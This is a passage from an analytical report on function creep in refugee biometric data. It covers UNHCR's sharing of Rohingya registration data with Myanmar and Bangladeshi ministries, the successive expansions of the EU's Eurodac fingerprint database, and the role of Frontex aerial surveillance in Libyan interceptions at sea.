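UNHCR denied any wrongdoing in its *News comment* (2021), issued the day the findings came out. It said that the registration was primarily meant to provide protection, documents and assistance, and that staff had told every family so. According to the agency, establishing where refugees had lived in Myanmar, and hence their right to return, was a separate purpose, for which staff had expressly asked each family a separate question: whether Bangladesh could share its data with Myanmar. UNHCR said staff had counselled people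 individually in their own languages and confirmed each family's answer at least twice before taking a signature. It added that an information campaign beforehand had explained that refusing would not affect aid, and that families who refused had received the same services as everyone else.

UNHCR also defended the purpose of sharing the data. Most Rohingya have no papers proving that they come from Myanmar, and Myanmar's government calls them Bengalis to imply that they don't. UNHCR argued that stateless refugees have a right to return to the country where they used to live, that this right does not expire, and that establishing former residence protects it. Any return would have to be voluntary, and UNHCR said conditions in Myanmar were not yet safe enough. In correspondence with Human Rights Watch, it added that its monitoring had found no harm to refugees or their relatives from the data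 sharing. It conceded that in some cases a fuller explanation might have helped people understand.

UNHCR's critics tend to give the argument about return too little weight. Official recognition as former residents is valuable to people whose government denies that they belong in the country. But this does not show that Myanmar needed the data in 2018 or 2019, when nobody could safely go back. UNHCR could have recorded the evidence and kept it until a refugee asked to return. Under its own global guidelines, UNHCR should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of the country of origin.

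The two accounts of consent are incompatible, since UNHCR describes a signature from every family and the interviewees remember none. If independent auditors could check a sample of the signed forms, that would settle much of the dispute. Without such a check, the size of the lists provides some evidence. In June 2021, Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* put the number of refugees registered under the joint process since the 2017 crackdown at 852,701. By then, Bangladesh had submitted names equal to about 97% of that figure. UNHCR said that the vast majority had consented but did not say how many had refused. Either hardly anyone refused, which would be surprising among people who had protested against the registration because they feared their data would reach Myanmar, or refusing did not reliably keep a name off the lists. Both may be partly true, because a family that refused UNHCR in 2018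 could already have been in the government's earlier records.

### Consent when refusal may cost food

Even if UNHCR's account is right in every detail, consent would still be doubtful. UNHCR's own guidance says that a person must have a genuine choice and be able to refuse without adverse consequences. A rule that refugees keep their rations if they refuse can meet that standard only if they know the rule and believe it while sitting opposite an official who is about to decide whether to issue the card.

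The one interviewee who remembered being asked about sharing data with Myanmar did not believe he could refuse and still get his card. "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card," he told Human Rights Watch. UNHCR's handbook on voluntary repatriation tells staff never to link registration directly with registration for return, because refugees may conclude that they must sign up for return to get assistance. UNHCR replied that this rule covers signing up to return, not eligibility checks. That reading may be correct, but the man still thought he had to agree in order to get his card, which is the kind of conclusion the rule was meant to prevent.

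In May 2023 UNHCR announced a mandatory update of biometric records in Nayapara and Kutupalong, two camps where many families have lived since the early 1990s. Everyone aged five or over had to give fingerprints and iris scans. Between 300 and 400 families refused and lost their food rations and cooking fuel, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees*. In a letter of 17 March 2025, UNHCR's head of operations in Cox's Bazar, the district where the camps are, confirmed that people without biometric registration could not receive humanitarian assistance.

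The families refused because they feared that their data could reach the authorities in Bangladesh or Myanmar, and because the new cards would not carry the word "Rohingya". They held a sit-in, wrote to officials and complained to four UN special rapporteurs.

In Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*, UNHCR said that refugees may object to the processing of their data, and that staff had reviewed the objections, offered counselling and found no special risk that would justify an exception. It said it reserved food for people whose identity it had verified because funds were shrinking and it had to prevent aid from being diverted. It also said that shelter, schooling and health care remained open to everyone, and that the families could still enrol at any time. But refugees told The Diplomat that clinics had turned away people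 with old documents.

Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, since a family that registers twice takes food from others. But these families were refusing to enrol, whereas the question in 2018 was whether people who did enrol would let their data go to Myanmar. UNHCR can consistently say that refusing to enrol means losing food, while refusing to share data never did. That distinction is hard for a refugee to rely on when the same agency asks both questions. Privacy International, a digital rights group, argues that consent is not free when refusing could mean losing life-saving services. The Red Cross has tried to reduce the problem by designing a system that avoids storing aid recipients' biometrics centrally.

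UNHCR no longer claims to rely on consent. Its current privacy notice lists the legal basis for processing refugees' data as the agency's mandate, public order, security and a Bangladeshi data protection ordinance of 2025. It warns that objecting may sometimes lead to deregistration and the loss of aid. This is more candid than a tick box for consent, but it also means that refugees' protection now depends on the promises the agency and the government have made to each other.

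### Ministries and the voter roll

In March 2025 Bangladesh's Election Commission announced that it would get access to the refugees' biometric data, which it wanted in order to stop Rohingya from registering as voters and obtaining national identity cards. DigiBanglaTech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database* (2025) reports that the director general of the commission's national identity wing, A. S. M. Humayun Kabir, said UNHCR had agreed to the access under its memorandum with the government. The next day, Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR-Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution* (2025) described strong opposition among refugees.

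Five months later the commission still had no access to the refugee database. In *Bangladesh EC yet to access 'Rohingya database', raising concerns over fake IDs* (2025), Kabir said that the foreign ministry had told his staff the data would go to another ministry instead. He wanted to check applicants' fingerprints against the database automatically. Without that check, people in areas such as Cox's Bazar had to produce land deeds, educational certificates and their parents' identity cards, and committees of officials and local representatives reviewed their cases.

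This proposal is a clearer case of function creep than the lists for Myanmar, because it would use both the refugee register and the matching software to screen voters. The commission has a genuine concern, since people have been caught using forged documents, and an automatic check might spare honest applicants some paperwork. But a false match, which makes a refugee look like a cheat at registration, would affect Bangladeshi citizens at the Election Commission. They would be mistaken for refugees and might have to fight for the right to vote.

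The commission still had no access in June 2026, according to Risingbd's Bangla report *রোহিঙ্গা তথ্য যাচাইয়ে ‘ডাটাবেজ নয়, এপিআই’ চায় ইসি* (2026). The earlier plan had stalled over whether the commission or the technology ministry would control the data. Officials now preferred an API, a software link that would let them check individuals without holding a copy of the database. That would leave fewer copies to leak or pass on, but the commission would still use the refugees' fingerprints for the same new purpose.

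UNHCR has agreed to a much broader arrangement, due to start in 2026. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* sets out the terms. Seven government bodies will be able to see refugees' basic details, photographs and fingerprints through a new database built by the Bangladesh Computer Council, a state agency. The seven include the home and foreign ministries, the passport department, the telecoms regulator and the Election Commission. The stated aims include accurate voter rolls, camp security and preventing the misuse of citizenship documents. Refugees are also meant to benefit, most immediately by being able to buy SIM cards legally.

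UNHCR stresses that the government will receive no new categories of data, but this is a poor answer because the new uses don't need any. Calling access for passport and election officials "improved data processing" also presents a new kind of use as an upgrade to the existing one. UNHCR has, however, published the list of bodies and their purposes, which is more information than refugees were given in 2018. It says it has checked the plan against UN standards, its own data protection framework and the 2018 memorandum.

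It also says Bangladesh has given assurances that it will not share the data with Myanmar. According to the privacy notice, the 2018 memorandum already prohibits this unless UNHCR judges conditions suitable for return and the refugee has made an informed decision to go. If the memorandum said so from the start, the lists submitted from 2019 onwards are hard to explain, because UNHCR did not consider Myanmar safe. Perhaps the original text allowed eligibility checks with the refugee's consent, which is how UNHCR described the system in 2021. Outsiders couldn't tell, because when Human Rights Watch asked for a copy, UNHCR said it needed Bangladesh's permission, and Bangladesh had not replied by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings. UNHCR more recently told Biometric Update that it does not share Rohingya biometrics with Myanmar, but its statement does not mention that Bangladesh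 shared them.

### Myanmar's count

Myanmar is still working through the lists. Bangladesh's foreign minister told parliament in 2026 that the government had sent data on 829,036 people in six phases, and that Myanmar had recognised 253,964 of them as former residents by January, as BNI's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation* reports. By 31 July the number had risen to 308,797. ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) gives the full count, which Myanmar's foreign ministry based on a slightly smaller total of 828,824 names:

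| Result by 31 July 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Accepted as former residents of Rakhine | 308,797 |
| Could not be verified | 113,507 |
| Labelled as involved in terrorism | 4,241 |
| Not yet checked | 402,279 |

Bangladesh rejected several elements of Myanmar's statement on 18 August, according to BSS's *Dhaka rejects Myanmar’s erroneous statistics on Rohingyas* (2026).

The 4,241 are in the most danger. Myanmar's label is only an accusation, and the ministry may have reached it just by comparing names with its own lists of suspects. But it could now have each person's photograph, thumbprint and relatives' names, and some of those relatives may still live in Rakhine. One man told Human Rights Watch that Myanmar had listed him as a suspected member of a Rohingya armed group and then approved him for return. He feared the approval was a trap to arrest him.

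Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, three years after that government began receiving the lists, and the data stayed in the country. A refugee who agreed to share data in 2018 could not have agreed to share it with the military government that followed, and UNHCR has no way of getting the copies back.

### Has anyone been sent back?

There is no documented case of Bangladesh forcing a registered refugee from the camps back to Myanmar because of the lists. Human Rights Watch had found none by 2021. In August 2026, Myanmar said that no one had returned under the repatriation arrangements of 2018 and 2019, according to Tabla!'s *Myanmar Confirms over 300,000 Rohingya Refugees in Bangladesh Verified for Repatriation*.

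Bangladesh turns Rohingya back at the border. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026) records 4,808 people affected in 2025 and 7,678 in 2024. These people were trying to enter the country, and nothing connects their treatment to the registration data.

The harm on record falls short of forced return, but families hid because their names were on a list. One family said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze their hut if they did not go back. In November 2018, an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to round up the first approved group and put them on buses. Arrest on return, detention in the fenced camps that Myanmar has built for returnees, and identity cards that treat Rohingya as non-citizens are still fears, but they are reasonable because Myanmar holds the data.

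One safeguard that did work was UNHCR's interviews with the people Myanmar had approved for return. Almost all said they did not want to go, and Bangladesh did not make them. Fighting has also delayed returns. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, has captured much of Rakhine from the military, and Bangladesh and Myanmar both say the area is not yet secure enough for returns to begin. If the fighting stops, refugees will depend much more on the interviews to avoid being sent back against their will.

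The genocide judgment gives the lists new importance. The court ordered Myanmar to allow a "safe, voluntary and dignified return" and to pay compensation, and Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done, according to *Can the UN make Myanmar comply with the Rohingya genocide ruling?* (2026). President Min Aung Hlaing has said that Myanmar will not carry out requirements it considers inappropriate. If Myanmar does comply, somebody will have to decide who once lived in Rakhine. Recognition could then help the 308,797 people already recognised, as UNHCR argued it would, but Myanmar could also use the process to exclude the 113,507 people it says it cannot verify.

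## Eurodac: asylum fingerprints opened to the police

Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, began operating in 2003 to help governments work out which country had to handle an asylum claim. Since July 2015 police have also been able to search it for suspects. It held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2025, according to *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system.

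Eurodac was created for an administrative purpose within a system for protecting refugees. It has never provided food or shelter, and one of its main uses is to help a government send an applicant back to another country. This report includes it because the fingerprints come from people asking for protection, who have to give them when they apply. Unlike in the Delhi and Rohingya cases, EU legislators made every major change openly, in published laws, so Eurodac is a good test of whether open debate is enough to prevent function creep.

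### One country for each claim

Under the Dublin Convention of 1990, and the EU laws that later replaced it, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim. Suppose someone applies in Italy and again in Germany a year later. German officials take prints of all ten fingers and send them to the central database, where software compares them with prints sent by other countries. A match, or "hit", reveals the Italian application, and Germany can ask Italy to take the person back. In 2025 new asylum applications produced 210,471 hits against earlier applications in other countries.

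The first Eurodac law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000), allowed the database to process data only for applying the Dublin Convention. A record contained fingerprints, the person's sex, a reference number and a few dates and places, but no name. If a country recognised someone as a refugee, the database blocked that person's record and reported no match if a later search found it.

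This protection had one gap. The limit on purposes applied to the central copy in Eurodac, but not to what a country did with the same fingerprints in its own databases under its own law, so a country could let its police search the prints it had taken itself. All three Eurodac laws have kept that exception.

The table compares the three laws.

| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
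| Period of use | 2003 to July 2015 | July 2015 to June 2026 | From 12 June 2026 |
| Purposes | Applying the Dublin rules | Applying the Dublin rules; police searches | Ten, including asylum, immigration control, child protection, policing, visa checks and statistics |
| Whose data it stores | Asylum applicants; people caught crossing the border irregularly | The same | Also people found staying illegally, people disembarked after rescue at sea, and refugees in resettlement schemes; people with temporary protection from 2029 |
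| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Storage: asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage: irregular border crossings | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |
| Storage: people found staying illegally | None (compared, then erased) | None (compared only) | 5 years |
| Who may search | Asylum and immigration authorities | Also police and Europol | Also visa and travel-authorisation authorities |
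| Police access to recognised refugees' data | None | For three years after recognition | Until the data are erased |

The 2013 law shortened the storage period for border crossings by six months, but the 2024 law then more than tripled it.

### What police had to show under the 2013 law

In November 2005, two years after Eurodac started, the European Commission suggested that security authorities could search it in well-defined cases. The Commission accepted that the threshold for searching Eurodac had to be much higher than for a criminal database, because Eurodac holds the fingerprints of "persons with a clean criminal record". The European Parliament and Council approved police access eight years later in *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013).

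A police force that wanted to search Eurodac under that law had to go through these steps:

1. It first searched its own country's fingerprint databases, those of the other member states, and the EU's database of visa applicants. It could go on to Eurodac only if none of them had identified the person. It could leave out other countries' databases if it explained why they were unlikely to help, and the visa database if that system's own rules did not allow the search.
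2. A police unit on an official list then wrote a request with reasons. The case had to involve terrorism or another serious crime on an EU list, with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and an overriding public security concern.
3. The request had to relate to a specific case. The law prohibited systematic comparisons, such as running every unsolved print through the database.
4. The unit had to show reasonable grounds for thinking that the search would contribute substantially to the case, for example because it had evidence that the suspect or victim was an asylum seeker.
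5. A separate verifying authority checked all this and forwarded the fingerprints. In an emergency it could forward them first and check afterwards. If the search turned out to be unjustified, the police had to erase what they had received.

These conditions are far stricter than any the Delhi police had to meet. Their weakest point is the verifying authority, which had to act independently but could be part of the same organisation as the detectives whose requests it checked. The 2013 law also barred agencies that dealt only with national security intelligence, and it let police search a recognised refugee's data for three years. After that, the database blocked the record, and a police search that matched it came back negative.

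A hit showed the police which country had taken the fingerprints, when and where, and gave them a reference number. Eurodac did not hold names, but the police could presumably use the number to ask that country who the person was.

### How often police have searched

Police have used Eurodac very little. In 2025 national forces made 362 searches and Europol, the EU's police agency, made 741. These figures were down 57% and 34% respectively from 2024, which implies about 840 national searches and 1,120 by Europol that year. The 1,103 searches in 2025 were less than 0.1% of the fingerprint sets authorities sent to the database that year. The share was about the same in 2024, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2024*.

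The numbers may be this low because the conditions worked as intended and discouraged everything except serious requests. Another plausible explanation is that the police never needed the database much, in which case the argument that access was "necessary" was weak from the beginning. Both may be partly true. The number of searches is not enough to judge whether access was necessary, because a single search that identified a murderer could justify an elaborate system. The number of hits is not enough either, because a hit shows only that the person once applied for asylum or crossed a border irregularly. The useful figure would be the number of cases that police solved with Eurodac and could not have solved without it.

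The searches also affect more people than their number suggests. By eu-LISA's classification, 844 of the 1,103 searches in 2025, about 77%, used a trace found on a surface or object rather than a full set of prints taken from a known person. The software compares the trace with the stored prints and returns a list of the best-matching candidates. Each of these searches therefore covers millions of asylum seekers, and anyone whose prints happen to resemble a smudged trace may end up on the list.

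Immigration control is a much larger use of Eurodac than policing. In 2025 authorities sent in 283,879 sets of fingerprints from people they had found staying illegally, more than 250 times the number of police searches. About 185,600 hits showed that the person had previously applied for asylum. The first law already allowed these checks, but the database did not keep the fingerprints afterwards, whereas it now keeps them for five years. Public argument about Eurodac has focused on the police, although keeping these fingerprints probably affects far more people.

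### The case for police access and the objections

The case for police access is that an asylum database might identify people whom police databases can't. A fingerprint at a crime scene may be the only evidence, and the person who left it may never have been arrested in Europe. The same search can identify a victim, including someone whom traffickers have moved across several borders under different names.

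The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opposed the change while legislators were debating it. In a September 2012 opinion, it argued that already having the data did not justify using them for another purpose, and that the Commission had not shown why the police needed asylum seekers' fingerprints in particular. UNHCR warned the same year that the searches could stigmatise asylum seekers by associating them with serious crime.

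The stigma argument does not depend on any officer being prejudiced. Two people with no criminal record might leave fingerprints in a room where a murder later takes place. If one of them once applied for asylum, the police can identify and question that person, while the other may have no fingerprints on file. Over many investigations, asylum seekers will come under suspicion more often than other people who behave in the same way. The Commission raised the possibility of indirect discrimination in its own evaluation, and legislators responded in 2013 by asking for it to be monitored regularly.

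Supporters can reply that the conditions keep this harm small, and at about a thousand searches a year they have a point. The objection about necessity is harder to answer. The 2013 law partly met it by letting police search Eurodac only after trying other databases, but that defence depends on the conditions staying in place.

### What changed in 2024

Legislators soon began to loosen the conditions. In October 2015, three months after police searches first became possible, EU governments endorsed a plan to explore using Eurodac for deportations. The Commission proposed a new law in 2016, citing the previous year's refugee crisis in the recitals, which are reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2016)272*. Negotiations took eight years and ended with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024).

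Eurodac is no longer strictly a last resort for police, though they must still have a specific case of serious crime, reasonable grounds and the approval of a verifying authority. They must still check national and other member states' fingerprint databases first, but they can now search Eurodac even if those checks have identified the person. The stated reason is that some suspects use several identities. Searching the visa database first is now optional. Police can skip all these database checks if the common identity repository, a new store that links several EU databases, shows that Eurodac has a record of the person.

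Police can also search with a name or a document number, where the old law allowed only fingerprints. This is possible because the records now include names, nationality, date and place of birth, a facial image and, where available, a scan of a passport or identity card. Officials must also add a "security flag" for anyone who appears to be a threat because they are violent, unlawfully armed or clearly linked to terrorism or another serious crime.

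The 2024 law also dropped two other safeguards, with less notice. It no longer explicitly excludes agencies that work only on national security intelligence, though the practical effect may be small because any authority that a country designates must still be responsible for dealing with terrorism or serious crime. It also removes the three-year limit on police access to recognised refugees' data. eu-LISA reported 1,626,241 blocked sets of fingerprints for 2025. The new law makes no exception for them, so police may now be able to search refugees' records that the old law had closed to them.

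Most people disembarked after search and rescue, who now have their own category in Eurodac, would probably have been fingerprinted before as people who had crossed a border irregularly by sea. Legislators said that a separate category would give a more accurate picture of migration and of countries' rescue work, and that it should not lead to different treatment. But Eurodac now keeps these people's records for five years, whereas it used to keep border-crossing records for 18 months. Although the rescue is humanitarian, the records serve the same ten purposes as any others in the database.

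The 2013 law prohibited countries from passing Eurodac data to governments outside the Dublin system. The 2024 law keeps that general rule but makes an exception for deportations, so that a country of origin can identify its citizen and issue travel papers. The member state that supplied the data must agree, and the authorities must tell the person that the data may be shared. The authorities may not disclose that the person applied for asylum, and the ban on returning people to persecution still applies.

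These protections are better than those the Rohingya had, because the data concern one person at a time and a court can enforce the rules. But a government that receives fingerprints and a photograph from Europe may well guess that one of its citizens asked for asylum there.

### Children from the age of six

Child protection was the main public justification for lowering the minimum age for fingerprinting from 14 to six. Some children travelling to Europe are separated from their families, and some disappear from reception centres. If a girl registered in Greece turns up alone in Belgium under another name, a fingerprint match could establish, more reliably than a photograph or surname, who she is and where her parents were last seen. Legislators also hoped the data would help police find trafficked children.

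The law requires authorities to collect much more data than they need for this purpose. It covers every child aged six or over in the listed groups, including those who arrive with both parents and are never separated from them. It sets the same retention period for children as for adults, so a six-year-old asylum applicant's record stays in the database until they are 16, unless they become an EU citizen first. A narrower law might have covered only unaccompanied children, or allowed younger children's records to be used only to trace them.

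The wording of the 2024 law also suggests that child protection was not the only reason. The law lists it among Eurodac's ten purposes, but the article that obliges countries to take biometric data names only four: asylum, resettlement, the control of irregular immigration and temporary protection. National authorities get ordinary access for the same four purposes. A child protection agency cannot search Eurodac itself and would depend on an immigration office to notice a match and pass it on. This can still help a lost child, but as a by-product of a system that legislators designed for migration control.

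Police can use the data against children as well as to protect them. The preamble stresses trafficking and other crimes against children, but the binding text allows police to use the records of a child under 14 against that child if there are additional grounds to think the data necessary for investigating a serious offence. Officials may not use force to take a child's fingerprints, but where national law permits, they may use "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort. The law does not define the difference between force and coercion.

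It will be hard to tell whether the change helps children. eu-LISA must publish the number of people registered as minors every month, but the required statistics do not include a separate count of missing children found. That count would be the most obvious way to assess child protection as a justification for collecting the data.

### The new rules since June 2026

Since the 2024 law began to apply on 12 June 2026, countries have had to send facial images to Eurodac, which stores them and returns them alongside a fingerprint hit. Eurodac may not compare faces until eu-LISA has studied whether the software would be reliable enough, including for children. That study is due by 12 June 2027, and the software must follow within a year of its completion, so face searches may not start until 2028. They are meant mainly for people whose fingerprints officials cannot take or use.

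Testing the software before using it is sensible, but collecting the images before the test makes a negative result less likely to matter. By then the database will hold many faces, and the law already requires the software. In its opinions on the successive drafts, in September 2016 and November 2020, the EDPS asked both times for a fuller assessment of the effects on privacy and other rights.

The 2025 statistics cover the last full year under the old rules, so they cannot show the effect of wider police access. Member states and Europol must report every two years on their searches, including how many cases ended in a successful identification. The Commission's first overall evaluation is due in June 2029, three years after the rules took effect. A sharp rise in searches would be an early warning sign, since the number was falling before legislators relaxed the conditions.

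### Can a public law be function creep?

By Koops's definition, the 2013 change was probably not function creep. It was a change in kind, but legislators made it openly. They wrote in the preamble that police access was "a change of the original purpose" and an interference with the right to private life. They had debated it for years, heard the objections and attached conditions.

The preamble to the 2024 law is less candid than the 2013 preamble. It describes police access as "a further development to the original purpose", while the 2013 preamble used similar words but presented it as a change of purpose. Legislators did openly state that they were expanding and simplifying police access. The loss of limits on refugees' data and intelligence agencies is much easier to miss, because a reader has to compare the two laws to see it.

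As with Sweden's surveillance laws, each exception became the starting point for the next. The debate in 2013 was over whether police should be able to search an asylum database at all, and by 2024 it was over whether the procedure was too cumbersome. It is usually easier to win an argument for relaxing a condition than one for a new power, so a series of public decisions can produce a result that legislators might have rejected as a single proposal. Eurodac went from one purpose to ten this way. All three laws limit the use of the data to the purposes set out in the rules, but this did not prevent the expansion because the legislators bound by the list of purposes could also extend it.

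Greater parliamentary involvement did not make Eurodac narrower. The European Parliament had only an advisory role in the first law. It adopted an opinion in November 1999, and the European Commission responded with its *Amended proposal for a Council Regulation concerning the establishment of "Eurodac"* (2000). The Council, which represents national governments, then legislated alone. Parliament was a full co-legislator for the two laws that expanded the system.

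Its approval still has value because it produced published conditions, search logs, penalties for misuse, yearly independent audits of police use and regular statistics. Outsiders can find out how many times police searched Eurodac in 2025, whereas in Delhi a newspaper had to reveal that the police were scanning protesters at all. Courts can also review a law. The EU's Court of Justice struck down an entire directive on storing phone and internet records in 2014, and it could strike down parts of the Eurodac law if it found them disproportionate.

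Approval means much less for the people in the database. Asylum seekers cannot vote for the parliament that decides what happens to their fingerprints, and a later vote cannot change what they were told when the prints were taken. When someone applied for asylum in 2012, the law gave police no access to the central database. The record could stay there for ten years, and police could legally search it for the last seven.

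## Frontex: aircraft and drones over the Mediterranean

Frontex, the European Union's border agency, watches the central Mediterranean from hired aeroplanes and a drone, and says that this surveillance saves lives. It also passes the positions of migrants' boats to Libya, whose forces take the people on board back there. Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics, a research group that investigates violence at borders, estimate that Frontex helped Libyan forces return about 10,000 people in 2021, almost a third of everyone those forces returned that year.

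People who come ashore in Italy after a rescue go into Eurodac. Whether they reach Italy at all can depend on whom Frontex alerts.

### From the camera to the patrol boat

Private companies operate the aircraft under contract. Since May 2021 the fleet has included a Heron, an unarmed drone that flies from Malta and can spend many hours off the Libyan coast. The Italian publication Altreconomia calculated in 2024 that Frontex had spent more than €500 million on aerial surveillance of the Mediterranean since 2017.

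*How Europe's Border Agency Works With Libya to Turn Back Migrants* (Urbina, 2021) describes one interception. At about 5 p.m. on 4 February 2021, a plane circled a raft carrying more than a hundred people, roughly 70 miles north of Libya. Its camera sent live video to Frontex's headquarters in Warsaw. Two hours later, a Libyan coast guard cutter caught up with the raft, well outside Libyan waters, and ordered it to stop.

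Staff in Warsaw decide when to raise the alarm and whom to alert. Frontex normally notifies the rescue coordination centres, the offices that direct rescues at sea, in the countries concerned. In this area those are Italy, Malta, Tunisia and Libya. According to *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean and criticises EU* (Monroy, 2026), the pilot also broadcasts a distress call on VHF channel 16, which every ship nearby can hear, but only if the crew considers the boat unseaworthy. Rescue charities don't receive the messages sent to the coordination centres, so they depend on this broadcast.

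Little of this surveillance is known to be automated. A crew flies the drone by remote control, and people watch the video and decide whom to tell. Sensors may help them pick out vessels, but none of the investigations into these flights describes software that selects which boats to report. The best-documented pattern recognition in the case is code that Border Forensics, one of the investigators, wrote to find the moments when Frontex aircraft turned to look at something.

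### Two aims from the start

Eurosur is the network through which Frontex and EU countries share information about the borders. The 2013 law that created it aimed both to combat illegal immigration and cross-border crime and to help protect migrants and save their lives. Migration control was therefore an original purpose of border surveillance alongside rescue, not a later addition.

While European ships patrolled near Libya, a single sighting could serve both rescue and border control. A plane would find a boat, a ship would take the people aboard, and officials in Italy would register them. Border Forensics' *EU's Drone Another Threat to Migrants and Refugees* describes how the EU then withdrew its ships but kept the aircraft. Libya had meanwhile declared its own search and rescue zone, and the EU and Italy were helping to equip its coast guard.

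Lighthouse Reports' *Frontex in the Central Mediterranean* describes two interpretations of that help. One is that Europe is building up a neighbour's capacity to rescue people and stop smugglers. The other, which independent experts and humanitarian groups support, is that Europe is directing a Libyan interception force while keeping enough distance to deny doing so.

Neither interpretation makes this a clear case of function creep. The drone arrived after the ships had left, so it was never part of the older arrangement. The argument for function creep is stronger for the aeroplanes, because reporting a boat's position began to have a different result once only Libya was likely to respond. Even so, it is more accurate to say that one of two original aims prevailed.

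Describing interceptions as rescues made the change harder to see. For *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye*, Fayol and Harari (2026) obtained leaked records from Irini, an EU naval operation that enforces the arms embargo on Libya. The records list Libyan interceptions as rescues, in the same column as rescues by charities and the Italian navy.

### Reconstructing 30 July 2021

Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics published the study *Airborne Complicity* in December 2022. They had sent Frontex 30 requests for information. In processing 27 of them, the agency identified thousands of relevant documents but released only 86, many heavily redacted.

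The investigators therefore reconstructed the flights themselves. No public list of the chartered aircraft existed, so they compared radio identifiers with those that journalists and Sea-Watch, a German rescue charity, had already linked to Frontex. They then bought tracking data covering May 2020 to September 2022. Coverage near Libya was patchy, but the tracks showed regular search patterns, interrupted by loops and sharp turns where a crew had probably spotted a boat.

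They examined one day, 30 July 2021, in detail. Human Rights Watch gives the times in GMT:

- At 05:20 the drone broke off its usual pattern and looped over one spot, probably because it had found a wooden boat carrying about 20 men.
- At 08:00 it looped again, where the boat would have been if it had kept heading north.
- At 12:28 the rescue ship Sea-Watch 3 happened upon a Libyan patrol boat intercepting the wooden boat, in international waters inside Malta's search and rescue area.

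At the time of the first loop, Sea-Watch 3 was about 30 nautical miles to the south, carrying out another rescue. Its crew then sailed north without knowing about the wooden boat, because neither Frontex nor any coastal authority had alerted them. Two oil tankers and a supply ship were also nearby, but none seems to have changed course.

The evidence about a rubber dinghy carrying about 120 people is more ambiguous. The drone looped near its likely position at 12:03, and a Libyan patrol boat later landed 121 people in Tripoli. But at 09:44 a man on the dinghy had told Alarm Phone, a hotline for people in distress at sea, that the Libyan coast guard had called to ask where they were. Alarm Phone had given the dinghy's satellite phone number to the Italian and Maltese authorities that morning, and one of them may have passed it to the Libyans. So the Libyans were looking for the dinghy more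 than two hours before the drone's loop, though the drone may still have helped them find it.

The most persuasive evidence for that day comes from Frontex itself. Its incident database recorded five boats that Frontex aircraft had detected, and Libyan forces intercepted all five. A classified EU document also listed five interceptions, at least three of which seem to match turns in the drone's track.

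The four survivors Human Rights Watch interviewed were apparently on other boats, which appear in no official log. They described seeing or hearing an aircraft before Libyan forces arrived and beat them or others on board. One man said he was beaten unconscious. Their accounts show what an interception can involve, but not which aircraft found which boat.

### What the correlation can show

For their statistical analysis of 2021 and 2022, the investigators combined figures from UN agencies, the Maltese government, Frontex's database and the classified report. They found that Libyan interceptions tended to be more frequent on days when Frontex aircraft flew more hours. They found no correlation between flying time and the death rate at sea.

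Human Rights Watch calls the first correlation moderate and statistically significant, while Border Forensics calls it moderate in one passage and moderate-to-strong in another. Many researchers would call a coefficient of 0.5 moderate, and at that size flight hours would account for about a quarter of the variation in interceptions (0.5 squared is 0.25). "Significant" means only that such a correlation would rarely appear by chance if flight hours and interceptions were unrelated.

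Good weather could also make flights and interceptions rise together, even if Frontex told Libya nothing. On calm days more boats leave Libya, patrol boats can go out after them, and aircraft can find them more easily. Frontex may also fly more when it expects more departures. Interceptions can in turn affect who sets out. *Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* (2022), a causal study of the route, found that the rate of successful crossings changes how people attempt the journey.

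The finding about deaths needs similar caution. If Frontex flew most when the crossing was most dangerous, its flights could save lives even if the data show no link between flights and the death rate. Many deaths at sea also go unrecorded. The result gives no statistical support to Frontex's claim that it saves lives, but it does not disprove the claim.

Border Forensics also says that Frontex does very little to detect boats whose passengers end up in Italy or Malta. But Frontex counted 433 detections in 2021, involving 22,696 people. If about 10,000 of them went back to Libya, more than half did not. Some presumably reached Europe, although other ships or aircraft may have found them before Frontex did.

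### Later counts

Records of individual boats are better evidence than the correlation because they show that Frontex saw them before Libyan forces reached them. Liminal, a research project founded at the University of Bologna, analysed 319,000 entries from Frontex's database. In 2024 it announced at least 240 new cases in which Frontex had reported a boat to Libyan or Tunisian forces, who then took the people back. It counted 473 boats in all that Frontex had detected before those forces intercepted them, and put the number of people returned between 2019 and 2023 at more than 27,000.

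The Irini records, which run from July 2019 to October 2024, support the same conclusion. Fayol and Harari counted 452 boats, carrying 23,499 people, that Libyan forces intercepted after Frontex detected them first. That is about 43% of the 1,053 Libyan interceptions in the records. In at least 54 cases, the Libyans were outside their own search and rescue zone. The two counts overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

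Frontex gave newer figures in answer to questions from Özlem Demirel, a German member of the European Parliament. Monroy reports that Frontex sent 484 alerts to the centre in Tripoli in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. By August 2026 it had sent another 158. Monroy describes a sharp increase in information-sharing, which is right for 2025, but in 2026 Frontex sent alerts at only a little over half the previous year's rate.

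A larger share of the alerts now seems to end in interception. Libyan forces intercepted people in 106 of the 158 cases, or 67%. In 2025, about a third of 704 sightings ended in interception by Libyan forces, which would be roughly half of the 484 alerts if every interception followed an alert. Monroy gives a lower share for 2026, "almost half of all cases". That figure presumably includes sightings that Frontex did not report to Tripoli.

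### Whom to alert

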